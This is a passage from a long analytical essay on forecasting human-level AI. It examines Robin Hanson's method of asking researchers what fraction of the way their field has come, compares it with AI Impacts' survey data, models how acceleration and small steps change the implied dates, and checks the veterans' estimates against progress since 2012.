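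The best recent evidence for Hanson's view comes from learned systems. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and measured how much computing each needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Including other studies' estimates for innovations they couldn't test raised the factor to about 76, hundreds of times less than 22,000.

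Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less computing than its predecessor to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to about 10^22 FLOP, typical for training a notable model in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At small scale, they estimated, algorithms may have improved by only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that hardware would gain in ten years under Moore's law.

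This fits one of Hanson's suggestions, that some better algorithms help only on bigger machines. But the result relies on a long extrapolation from experimental models with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, so a small error in the trend would change it greatly. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that the older design might have done better with enough tuning.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding but suggests another possible reason for it. Researchers may have chosen to work on algorithms that suit large models because they expected computing power to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they might look for methods that work well at a fixed size, and progress would slow less than the finding suggests.

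Gundlach and colleagues studied only neural networks, so none of this shows that MYCIN's successors needed faster machines. That question remains open for hand-written software. If somebody repeated hippke's two-way test with enough games and with programs without neural networks, I would give it more weight than the similarity of the average rates.

### How acceleration changes the date

Suppose a subfield covered 5% of the distance to human level in the last twenty years. Linear extrapolation gives 380 more years. To see what acceleration does, let the yearly rate of progress double every D years. If r is the rate today, the rate t years from now is r · 2^(t/D), with t negative for the past. Adding up the progress of the last twenty years means taking the integral from −20 to 0, which must come to 5%:

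∫ r · 2^(t/D) dt = r · (D / ln 2) · (1 − 2^(−20/D)) = 0.05

The remaining 95% takes T years, so the integral from 0 to T must be:

∫ r · 2^(t/D) dt = r · (D / ln 2) · (2^(T/D) − 1) = 0.95

Dividing the second equation by the first removes r, and rearranging gives the time left:

T = D · log₂(1 + 19 · (1 − 2^(−20/D)))

With D = 20, the bracket is 1 + 19 × ½ = 10.5. Its base-2 logarithm is about 3.39, so T is about 68 years. The table shows this and other cases, and how much of the 5% falls in each of the two decades the researcher is looking back on.

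| Rate of progress | Covered in the first decade | Covered in the second decade | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 20 years | 2.9% | 2.1% | Never arrives |
| Constant | 2.5% | 2.5% | 380 |
| Doubles every 50 years | 2.3% | 2.7% | 124 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 2.1% | 2.9% | 68 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 1.7% | 3.3% | 39 |

In the first case, all future progress adds only another 5%, so the subfield stops a tenth of the way to human-level ability. Even a doubling time of fifty years, which few people would notice during a career, shortens the wait by two-thirds.

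Acceleration also makes the fraction less important. At a constant rate, answers of 1% and 10% imply 1,980 and 180 more years. If the rate doubles every twenty years, they imply 113 and 49. Knowing whether progress is speeding up therefore helps a forecaster more than knowing exactly how much of the distance has been covered.

It is very hard to tell from a veteran's memory whether progress has been steady. To distinguish a constant rate from one that doubles every ten years, the veteran has to know whether the first decade brought 2.5% or 1.7% of the distance to human-level ability. The difference is less than one percentage point, and most of Hanson's respondents gave round answers such as 5% or 10%. Some reported a recent acceleration, but that is equally consistent with a doubling time of ten years and one of fifty.

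Uneven progress makes this worse. If a subfield advances in occasional leaps, as Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families do, the forecast can depend on when a single leap happens. If a leap worth 0.8% of the distance comes in the eleventh year instead of the ninth, a constant rate of progress looks like one that doubles every ten years, and the forecast falls from 380 years to 39.

Researchers could more easily notice acceleration if they remembered forty years of progress. A constant rate puts 5% in each half of that period, while a rate that doubles every ten years puts 5% in the later half and only 1.25% in the earlier half, a fourfold difference. But few researchers have worked in one subfield for forty years, and anyone who had done so by 2012 would have begun in the early 1970s, when MYCIN was new.

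## Can researchers judge what fraction of the way their field has come?

The veterans Hanson asked gave him round numbers from memory, in conversation. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers his question in a formal survey, and also asked them directly when machines would match people. The results let readers check whether his estimate of centuries came from his question or from the people he asked.

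### Hanson's question in a formal survey

The survey went to people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 352 who took part, 111 answered the fraction question, because each person received only a random selection of questions. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents named the research area they had worked in longest and how many years they had spent there. They then estimated how far the area had come since they started, as a percentage of the distance from its state at that time to human level. AI Impacts defined human level as the point where software would have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". Finally, respondents said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area.

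Hanson asked everyone about the same twenty years, while AI Impacts let each person count from when they started in the field. AI Impacts also left out his rule that a field should be judged by its old definition. It asked about the tasks "studied in this area". Most people would take that to mean the tasks studied now, which would tend to bring the implied date closer.

The question is also hard to apply to some areas. For speech recognition, level C is clear enough, since it means transcribing speech as well as a person does. But other respondents named areas such as Bayesian learning, optimization and learning theory. Human level at Bayesian learning could mean doing statistics as well as a statistician, or learning from experience as well as a child, so two people who agreed about everything the field had achieved could still give very different percentages.

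### The dates the answers imply

AI Impacts left out four answers of 100% or more. Including them would have moved the median by only two places in the ranking. For each of the other 107 answers, it calculated the years remaining as n/f − n, where f is the fraction of the way the field had come after n years, then subtracted four years to count from 2020. An answer of 20% after ten years gives 50 − 10 − 4 = 36 years, which is also the median for the whole group.

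| Group | Answers | Median years from 2020 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, 2012–2017 | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all respondents | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Machine learning as a whole | 69 (probably an error) | 32 | 2052 |
| Narrower areas | 70 | 44 | 2064 |

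The counts in the last two rows can't both be right, since they add up to 139. If the count for machine learning as a whole were 37 instead of 69, the total would be 107, so the 69 may have been copied from the figure for people with under ten years' experience.

The 372-year figure is only as precise as the single answer it comes from. In 2012, Melanie Mitchell estimated that analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way to human level in twenty years. At that rate, the whole distance would take 400 years (20 / 0.05). Subtracting the twenty years already past and the eight from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372. Her answer is the middle one of the fifteen, counting Hanson's own guess and ranking the two fields already at human level first. If she had said 6%, the result would have been 305 years.

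### Why veterans' answers give later dates

When AI Impacts compared the two surveys in 2020, Hanson pointed out by email that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. He suggested limiting the 2016 sample in the same way. Doing so raised the median from 36 years to 142, which was closer to 372 but still less than half of it.

But only eight people had been in their area that long, so the median depends on the two in the middle. An answer of 10% from a researcher with exactly twenty years in the area works out to 176 years from 2020, and an answer of 15% works out to 109. The 38 people with at least ten years are a better sample, and their median of 86 years supports the same conclusion, although the group includes the same eight.

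AI Impacts offers two explanations for the gap. Most of the progress may have come recently, in which case newcomers have seen only the fast years while veterans average them with slow ones. Or newcomers may overestimate how much recent progress matters. Hanson favours something like the second explanation, since he thinks veterans know about obstacles that newcomers haven't met. Newcomers' dates are the better guide if progress has sped up and the new pace lasts, but veterans' dates, which reflect a longer average, are better if the speedup was temporary.

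Another possibility is that people give much the same percentage however long they have been in a field. Suppose the typical respondent in the three experience groups had worked for 5, 15 and 25 years (these figures are guesses). The three medians would then correspond to answers of about 15%, 14% and 15%. The formula multiplies the years a person has worked by a number that depends only on the percentage, so if everyone answered "about 15%", veterans' dates would come out more than a century later than newcomers'.

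If a newcomer of five years and a veteran of 25 both say their field has covered 15% of the distance to human-level ability since they arrived, they can both be right only if the field made no progress in the twenty years between their arrivals. Covering 15% of the distance means making progress equal to 15/85, or about 18%, of what remains. What remains is the same for both of them, so their answers imply the same amount of progress since each arrived. At a steady pace, the veteran should answer 47% when the newcomer answers 15%. Even if the pace doubled every five years, the veteran should answer about 25%.

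So faster recent progress probably explains only part of the gap. Veterans may also place human level further away, as Hanson would expect, or people may pick a modest percentage without thinking much about the period it covers. Newcomers may also have chosen faster-moving areas than veterans did, in which case both groups could be right about their own fields. The published medians are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

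The answers about acceleration support the view that progress was faster in recent years. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said the second half of their time in the area had seen more progress, as did a majority in each experience group. In Hanson's survey the figure was 44%, or four of the nine people whose views on acceleration he recorded.

The two percentages aren't quite comparable. Most of the 2016 respondents had worked in their area for under ten years, so they were comparing two periods of less than five years each, both during or close to the spread of deep learning. The veterans' view is more informative because the second half of a twenty-year career began in about 2006, but there were only eight of them.

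If the acceleration continues, all the implied dates are too late, and even a modest acceleration is enough to take centuries off the estimate. Whether it continues may depend on what caused it. AI Impacts asked respondents how much less progress AI would have made in the past decade if hardware had become five times cheaper instead of twenty times. The median answer was 50% less, compared with 30% less if there had been half as many researchers. These are also guesses, but they suggest that many machine-learning researchers thought their recent pace depended heavily on cheaper computing.

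### Asking for a date instead

AI Impacts also asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this within 40 years, or by 2056, which is the same date that the fraction question implies.

This is a problem for Hanson's argument that a concrete question brings out obstacles that an abstract one hides, because in 2016 both kinds of question led to the same date. The long estimates appeared only among people with long experience, so the question alone doesn't produce them. It would help to know what dates the eight veterans gave when asked directly, but AI Impacts compared the two methods only for the whole group. Hanson could also object that the 2016 question left out his rule about old definitions.

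The exact match between the two methods is partly luck, because small changes in wording changed the direct answers a lot. When AI Impacts asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years, rather than the year when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 30%. When it asked some respondents about particular jobs and then about all jobs, the median wait for a 50% chance of full automation was 90 years.

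Hanson seems to have had this last result in mind when he said that people give dates about twice as far away for losing their jobs as for computers doing nearly everything. But AI Impacts asked when machines could do people's jobs, not when people would lose them, and it told respondents answering the question about all tasks to ignore how quickly employers would adopt the machines. That makes the inconsistency worse, because machines that can do every task can do every job, and a delay in adoption can't explain the later dates. Respondents even expected to wait 50 years for machines that could do the work of an AI researcher, ten years longer than for machines that could do everything.

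The order of the questions fits Hanson's psychological explanation. People considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before they were asked about all jobs, and perhaps this reminded them how much those jobs involve. People asked only about "every task" were given no specific jobs to consider.

The fraction question produced a similar result, however. Answers from respondents who named machine learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years, compared with 44 for those who named narrower areas such as robotics. AI Impacts found this surprising, because machine learning as a whole should reach human level only when its parts do. The difference is small and the two groups were different people, but it suggests that people can also answer a fraction question abstractly if the field is broad enough.

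The direct dates are also imprecise because they depend partly on how the survey answers are combined. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. This gave 45 years for all tasks and 122 for all jobs, compared with simple medians of 40 and 90. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both steps require judgement calls.

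The respondents' shorter-term forecasts offer a limited check on their judgement. A Rethink Priorities blog post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, compared their predictions about particular milestones with what had happened since, and gave them a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster would score 0. The respondents did somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time, but these questions were far easier than predicting the date of human-level AI.

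### Scott Alexander's complaint

Alexander objected to Hanson's method in May 2016, around the time of AI Impacts' survey. In his *Book Review* he called Hanson's preference for informal conversations over large surveys an extreme case of "isolated demands for rigor", his phrase for holding a claim to strict standards only when you dislike it. He wrote that Hanson would pick the survey methods and results that made AI look far away, however many AI scientists thought it was coming soon.

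Peter McCluskey, in his reply to the review, linked this complaint to a poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. They ran it in 2012 and 2013 and later posted the paper online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked four groups, including a sample of the hundred most-cited authors in AI, when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%. The overall median was 2040, and the most-cited authors' median was 2050. But the answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 153 years.

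Alexander was right about the sampling, but a large sample reduces only random error. If most researchers neglect the obstacles when they think about a distant date, surveying hundreds of them will not correct an error they share. Hanson had given a reason to distrust direct answers, and the gap between researchers' answers about all tasks and all jobs shows that his distrust had some basis.

Respondents to the 2016 survey, a properly chosen sample, answered a version of Hanson's question, which helps to separate the two issues. Their answers gave a figure of 36 years, a tenth of what Hanson's own respondents implied, which supports Alexander's suspicion that an informal poll could be badly misleading. Limiting the sample to veterans raised the figure to 142 years, which supports Hanson's view that experience matters. But the 2016 respondents all came from machine-learning conferences, and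 AI Impacts notes that none of them named analogical reasoning or knowledge representation, two of the fields where people wrote programs by hand. Hanson's small sample is therefore more relevant to the record of hand-coded AI.

McCluskey recommended using both methods. In *AGI Timelines* he observed that careful sampling is one of the usual marks of science, and that forecasters who ignore the outside view make large, well-documented errors. He criticised Hanson for using only one method to estimate how long AI will take, and for playing down his own experts' disagreement about whether progress was speeding up.

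McCluskey also suspected Alexander of a double standard. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* concentrates on a rapid jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI, although the experts Bostrom surveyed expected that step to take decades. McCluskey found no complaint from Alexander about that.

His advice is sensible, but he doesn't explain how to combine 40 years with several centuries. Averaging the two would mean little unless we knew why they differ. The longer figure deserves more weight if veterans see real obstacles, and the shorter one does if the recent acceleration will last.

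### The surveys after 2016

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2022, 2023 and late 2024. It published the last of these in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The combined forecasts for a 50% chance have moved much closer:

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
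| Late 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 and 2023 dates for jobs come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, and those for late 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Respondents have not become more consistent. In 2016 the expected wait for machines to do every job was 2.7 times as long as the wait for them to do every task, and by late 2024 it was about four times as long. The expected date for every task changed most between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Hanson might call that another reaction to an impressive demonstration, but researchers could also have learned something from ChatGPT about how fast the field was moving.

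It is unclear whether AI Impacts asked the fraction question after 2016. Almost all the questions in 2022 and 2023 were the same as in 2016, but its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) report no fractions or dates calculated from them. Portfolio reports none from the latest survey either. AI Impacts did record how many years the 2023 respondents had spent in their current field, which was part of the fraction question in 2016.

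Repeating the question, especially with the same people, would be a good test of researchers' judgement. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey and gave those who took part again the questions they had answered before. If a researcher said in 2016 that the field had covered 10% of the distance in ten years, they should have said 16% in 2022 if progress stayed steady, and more if it sped up. Answering 10% again would mean either that the field had made no progress in six years or that the researcher had adopted a more distant goal.

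## How progress in separate subfields adds up to broad ability

Even if every researcher had judged the fraction correctly, their answers would give a date for each subfield but not for AI as a whole. To get an overall date, someone must still decide how many subfields have to reach human level before a machine counts as broadly able. Four of the answers that Hanson collected show how much the date depends on that decision. The last column applies the formula n/f − n, with n = 20.

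| Subfield | Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |
| Language (Cardie's answer) | 20% | 80 |
| Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Under 1% | More than 1,980 |

If broad ability arrives when the fastest subfield reaches human level, it had already arrived when Hanson asked, but if it arrives only when the slowest does, it is about two thousand years away. The median of the four estimates is 230 years, halfway between the middle two, 80 and 380.

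The median depends on how we divide up the field. Without constraint satisfaction, it is 380 years. If we split language into translation, speech recognition and question answering, and give each 80 years, the median falls to 80. The slowest-subfield rule depends more on how we define broad ability. Leaving out physical skills, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, removes grasping from the list and brings the date forward by 1,600 years.

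Broad ability covers most kinds of mental task, rather than one or all of them, so neither the fastest nor the slowest subfield is a good guide to when it will arrive. If "most" means three of these four subfields, broad ability would take 380 years. Hanson interpreted "most" similarly, so he expected broad ability to take longer than the median subfield.

The chance of reaching broad ability also depends on whether subfields advance separately or together. Suppose ten subfields each have a 50% chance of reaching human level by a certain year. If they advance independently, the chance that all ten reach it is about one in a thousand. Each would need a 93% chance for the combined chance to be 50%. But if a single advance would bring all ten to human level, the combined chance stays near 50%.

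### Hanson's many tools

Hanson expects subfields to advance separately because he thinks intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general. *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), a set of notes by the foundation Open Philanthropy, describes this view. To him, the brain seems to contain many modules with different structures, and a single mental task may use several of them. The more modules there are, the less improving one of them helps the whole. He compared this with the economy, where Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the whole world economy.

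In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson argued that for almost all tools, including what people learn at school or work and what companies know, most of the value lies in a large number of specific things. He suspected that people expect intelligence to be different because they picture someone like the mathematician John von Neumann and assume he was better at about five core things rather than at 100,000 small ones.

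He also warned against judging the brain by its volume. An ordinary program of 100,000 lines may spend 90% of its time running only 100 of them. A brain runs its parts in parallel, so the equivalent of those 100 lines would take up 90% of the space. A scientist could understand nearly all of the brain's volume and still know very little about how the whole brain works.

Hanson relied mainly on citations to judge the size of innovations. Most papers receive few citations, and the most-cited papers account for a relatively small part of the total. He said this pattern holds in every field, including mathematics. He also recalled that a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 rises fairly smoothly, and that the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. Big ideas usually need many smaller ones before they work, which smooths progress further. He remembered a blog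 post that found AlphaGo ahead of the trend over time but on trend for the computing power it used.

The locomotive data are better evidence than the citation data because they measure how well something worked, while citations measure attention. If researchers cite the best recent work in their field however large an advance it is, the citation pattern will look the same whether the field progresses in large jumps or small steps. Hanson considered this possibility and thought it unlikely.

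Bottlenecks give another reason to look at the slower subfields. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how much AI could speed up a field of research and finds that this depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. For example, if AI did 80% of the work instantly and people took as long as ever over the rest, the whole job would go only five times faster.

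### Small steps and early surprises

Hanson thought that small steps made an early arrival less likely than a constant yearly chance implies. To see how much less, suppose the average wait is 200 years. If a single discovery is missing and is equally likely in any year, the chance of getting it within 20 years is about 10%. Now suppose that there are k steps, taken one after another, each with an average wait of 200/k years. The average total is still 200 years, but an early arrival requires nearly all the steps to come early. The chance of finishing within t years is

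P = 1 − e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!), where λ = kt/200

Here λ is the expected number of steps in t years. For two steps in 20 years, λ is 0.2, and P is 1 − e^(−0.2) × 1.2, or 1.8%.

| Number of steps | Chance of arrival within 20 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 39% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 11% |
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million | 3% |

Hanson said that if progress isn't lumpy, AI will take as long as the average, give or take 10%. In this model, a 10% spread corresponds to about a hundred steps.

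But the tiny chances in the table are right only if we know the average wait. Suppose there are ten steps, and a 10% chance that the veterans are badly wrong and the average wait is only 20 years. In that case, AI would have a slightly better than even chance of arriving within 20 years. This makes the overall chance about 5%, hundreds of thousands of times higher than the table's figure. Small steps therefore rule out an early surprise only if we are already very confident that AI is far away.

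Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could be so confident. In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, he gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a mathematical problem that stayed unsolved for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on ideas that Richard Hamilton developed in the 1980s, so the progress looks gradual in hindsight, but before the proof appeared, nobody knew whether Hamilton's ideas were on the right track or how many steps were left. Byrnes saw the Wright brothers' aeroplane as a similar case. He argued that the usual citation pattern can't rule out sudden advances, because citations in mathematics and engineering follow it too. He thought the pattern showed only that academics work on many different problems.

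Byrnes is right about the citations, but his examples are less convincing as models of broad ability, because a proof is either complete or not, while a machine can visibly improve at one task after another. He allowed for this by asking whether AI would instead develop like Linux, the free operating system that went very gradually from almost useless to extremely useful.

### When one method replaces many

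The right rule also depends on whether the subfields are tasks or methods. In *AGI Timelines*, McCluskey thought the median was reasonable for tasks and suspected that tasks with slower progress might matter more. For methods, he expected a few good ones to make the typical method obsolete.

Leaving out the methods on Hanson's list doesn't by itself shorten his forecast, because the answers about tasks, such as language, grasping and computer-assisted training, have a median of 5%. A new method that speeds up many tasks could shorten it. To allow for this, we can take the fastest method for each task before combining the tasks. The table does this with made-up times for a new method, including the years needed to invent it.

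| Task | Years left with existing methods | Years left with the new method (invented) | Sooner of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Language | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Analogical reasoning | 380 | 30 | 30 |
| Robotic grasping | 1,980 | 100 | 100 |

The median falls from 230 years to 25, and the time for the slowest task falls from 1,980 years to 100. A veteran can estimate from experience the times for existing methods, but not for a method nobody has invented.

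Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that this kind of replacement had happened repeatedly. He wrote that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs because it always helps at first. Computing power hardly changes during a typical project, so there seems to be no better way to improve a program. Over a longer period, computing becomes far cheaper, the hand-built knowledge stops helping or gets in the way, and a general method that can use more computing overtakes the hand-built program.

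Sutton's examples came from four subfields:

- In chess, deep search beat programs that tried to capture human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened about twenty years later, with the help of learning from self-play.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s. Deep learning later went further in the same direction.
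- In vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features that people had chosen.

If Sutton is right, a straight-line projection of hand-coded progress overestimates what hand-written knowledge will achieve, because its gains level off. It also underestimates progress on the tasks themselves, because another method takes over. However, he chose examples that fit his lesson and didn't look for cases where built-in knowledge kept winning. His division also differs from the one between hand-coded and learned systems, since the chess program that beat Kasparov was largely hand-coded. The winning programs in his examples were still specialised. A chess program couldn't recognise speech, so researchers had to deal with each task separately.

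Hanson and Sutton agree more than their conclusions suggest. Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which is close to Hanson's view that intelligence needs many tools. But Sutton concluded that people should build only the methods that let a machine discover this complexity itself. Open Philanthropy had made a similar point in reply to Hanson in 2016, arguing that a very capable AI might be quite complicated, but that a few learning algorithms could have produced the complications. So Hanson could be right about how many tools intelligence needs and still overestimate how many of them people have to invent.

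### Testing whether design matters

In the interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said he would change his mind if a better architecture, or overall design, improved a system's performance by 10 or 100 times, because somebody could then find a new one and suddenly move far ahead. A 10% improvement would hardly affect his forecast. As an AI researcher, he had noticed that papers emphasized architecture, although good systems mostly seemed to be good because people had put a lot of work into them.

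Later estimates of the transformer's contribution differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that it was worth about a sevenfold increase in computing power, or nearly two years of ordinary progress in algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over the older design was about 77-fold at computing levels typical of 2017 and 352-fold at those typical of 2023, not counting later improvements in the balance between model size and training data. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer would then make up 72% of all the gains they could account for.

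The larger estimates meet Hanson's test if the extrapolation from small models holds, but the other results fit his view of innovation. Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested in a small transformer reduced the computing needed by less than half. Even the transformer's advantage grew gradually as people trained larger models. These studies measure only how much computing a model needs to learn to predict text, so they can't establish how many abilities a better design improves.

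### One model with uneven abilities

General-purpose models have weakened the assumption that each subfield needs its own program. Fourati compared four models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on the same 17 varied benchmarks. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scored zero in visual and auditory processing in 2023, while GPT-5 scored 40% in visual and 60% in auditory processing in 2025. Someone in 1992 would have expected separate groups of specialists to make such advances in vision and hearing.

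But the gains were uneven. Both models scored 30% on speed and 40% on retrieving long-term memories. These scores are from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since, but in 2026 Burnell and colleagues still expected abilities to be uneven, so they planned to measure each faculty separately.

This combination of shared progress and uneven results resembles another of Hanson's ideas, quoted in *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*. He suggested that the computing power tasks require follows a log-normal distribution, which means the number of tenfold increases needed forms a bell curve. Exponential growth in computing moves along this curve at a steady speed, so going from 16% of tasks to 50% takes as long as going from 50% to 84%, and reaching 98% takes the same time again. Growth in computing helps with every task, but the wait between doing most tasks and doing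 nearly all of them is still long.

If a weak ability also holds the others back, improving it near the end could raise overall ability much more than an ordinary average would show. Fourati calculated the effect of raising GPT-5's score for memory storage from zero to 30% while nothing else changed. The ordinary average would rise by three points, to 61%. The geometric mean, which gives much more weight to the weakest abilities, would rise from 16% to about 55%.

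If the weakest ability limits the rest, a modest improvement to it can greatly increase overall ability. This weakens Hanson's argument that improving one module does little for the whole, which holds if abilities simply add up. The slowest-subfield rule gives the latest dates for broad ability, but under it a sudden arrival is also more likely once only one important weakness remains.

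## What happened to the surveyed subfields after 2012

We can now check Hanson's estimate against progress since 2012. If AI covers 5–10% of the distance to human level in twenty years, it should have covered another 3.5–7% between 2012 and 2026. Together with the previous two decades, that would put AI 8.5–17% of the way from its 1992 level to human level. The veterans gave different percentages in different years, so each answer implies its own figure for 2026.

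| Subfield | Share covered in the 20 years before the answer | Total share due by 2026 at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 8.5% |
| Knowledge representation (Shanahan, 2012) | 10% | 17% |
| Language (Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 33% |
| Language (Kautz, 2016) | 10% | 15% |
| Robotic grasping (Dollar, 2014) | Under 1% | Under 1.6% |
| Explanations that people can understand (Husfeldt, 2017) | Under 0.5% | Under 0.8% |

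Nobody can tell whether a field is 8% or 12% of the way to human level, but the difference between 8% and 50% should be visible without an exact scale, so a rough check can still find a large error. We could also ask researchers the same question about 2006–2026. If the pace has stayed the same, they should again answer 5% or 10%.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected them to give much higher percentages. In a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), a blog post by Jotto999, he called Hanson's timelines "particularly crazy". He then edited the comment to go through the oldest answers on Hanson's list. He checked them informally, testing one field himself with ten questions and relying on his general impression of the others. He skipped knowledge representation because he didn't know what Shanahan had meant by it, and he admitted that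 he didn't know how to measure progress in computer-assisted training. His comment is still a useful starting point because he tried to check the veterans' numbers.

### Language

The prediction failed most clearly for language. At Cardie's pace, machines should now be a third of the way to human level, and at Kautz's pace, 15% of the way. But when Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a well-educated adult in 2025, the model got full marks in reading and writing. Christiano had already found it hard to think of a language task at which models were worse than people, and he thought people were mostly using language to pose harder problems of other kinds.

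A model that gets full marks on a set of tests may still read less well than a careful person in some situations. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still listed hallucination, or stating false things as if they were true, among AI's weaknesses. That is a serious fault in a system that summarises documents or answers questions. But for the prediction to hold, the remaining faults would have to make up two-thirds of the whole distance by Cardie's answer, or 85% by Kautz's. Machine translation and speech recognition weren't usable in the early 1990s, by Norvig's account, so it is hard to see how the progress from then to GPT-5 could be the smaller part of that distance.

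Cardie's answer was twice Kautz's, but both were far too low as forecasts, so the choice of veteran also matters little here.

### Describing video

*Video In Sentences Out*, the 2012 system that impressed Hanson, described video clips in sentences. It turned actions into verbs, people and objects into noun phrases, and their positions into phrases such as "to the left of". Judges rated 2,247 pairs of clips and sentences, and found 26.7% of the sentences true and 7.9% worth saying.

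Suppose that no system could do this in 1992, and that nearly every sentence a person wrote would be worth saying. Then 7.9% is the share of the distance covered in twenty years, which falls within Hanson's range. Another fourteen years at that pace would bring the figure to about 13%, so about seven out of every eight sentences would still be false or pointless. The same calculation for true sentences gives 45%.

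General-purpose models such as Google's Gemini can now describe ordinary video clips in connected paragraphs and answer questions about them. They make mistakes, but people would not use them if seven-eighths of their sentences were wrong or pointless. An exact comparison would require judges to rate a current model's sentences about the 2012 clips, but the gap is probably too large for that to change the conclusion.

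Machines have progressed less at seeing in general than at describing. GPT-5 scored only 40% in visual processing on the scale on which it got full marks for reading and writing. That is a reason to doubt Christiano's impression that machines were near or past human level in early vision, the field for which Meese had answered 5%. Christiano suspected that Meese had meant scientists' understanding of human vision, in which case better computer vision doesn't bear on his answer.

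### Analogy

Mitchell is known for Copycat, a program that solved puzzles about strings of letters. In a typical puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver has to change *ijk* in the same way. Most people answer *ijl*, because they see the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". Copycat used hand-coded concepts, including "successor", "last" and "opposite", and worked only on letter strings.

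Christiano picked ten problems of this kind at random from a list and gave them to the language model OpenAI was then selling. It solved nine. In the one it got wrong, *a* changes to *ab*, and the task is to say what *z* changes to. The model answered *zb*. Christiano presumed the right answer was *zy*, since no letter follows *z* and the neatest solution is to run the alphabet backwards.

With only ten problems, nine correct answers are compatible with a true success rate between about 55% and almost 100%. The model may also have seen some of the puzzles, with their solutions, in its training text. Even so, nobody had given it any concepts for letter puzzles, and it could do many other things.

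But letter puzzles are only a small part of analogy, and Mitchell was judging the whole field. In ordinary life, people notice that a quarrel at work resembles one in their family, or apply a lesson from one job to another, without being told to look for an analogy. MIT FutureTech wrote in April 2026 that AI still struggled with "forms of abstract reasoning that humans find easy". Models released later that year did much better on puzzles designed to test such reasoning, though in these puzzles, too, the problem is already set out for the solver.

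Suppose, cautiously, that machines are now only a third of the way to human-level analogy. They would then have covered 28% of the distance since 2012, eight times the 3.5% that Mitchell's pace predicted. Her estimate of past progress, 5% in twenty years, may still have been quite accurate, and it doesn't seem unreasonable given Copycat and its successors.

### Grasping

Dollar's answer of less than 1% implies that robotic grasping should now be less than 1.6% of the way to human level. Christiano found progress in the field hard to measure, but he thought it would be very difficult to argue that the field had covered less than another 10% of the way in the following decade. He suspected that machines might already be roughly at human level in simulation.

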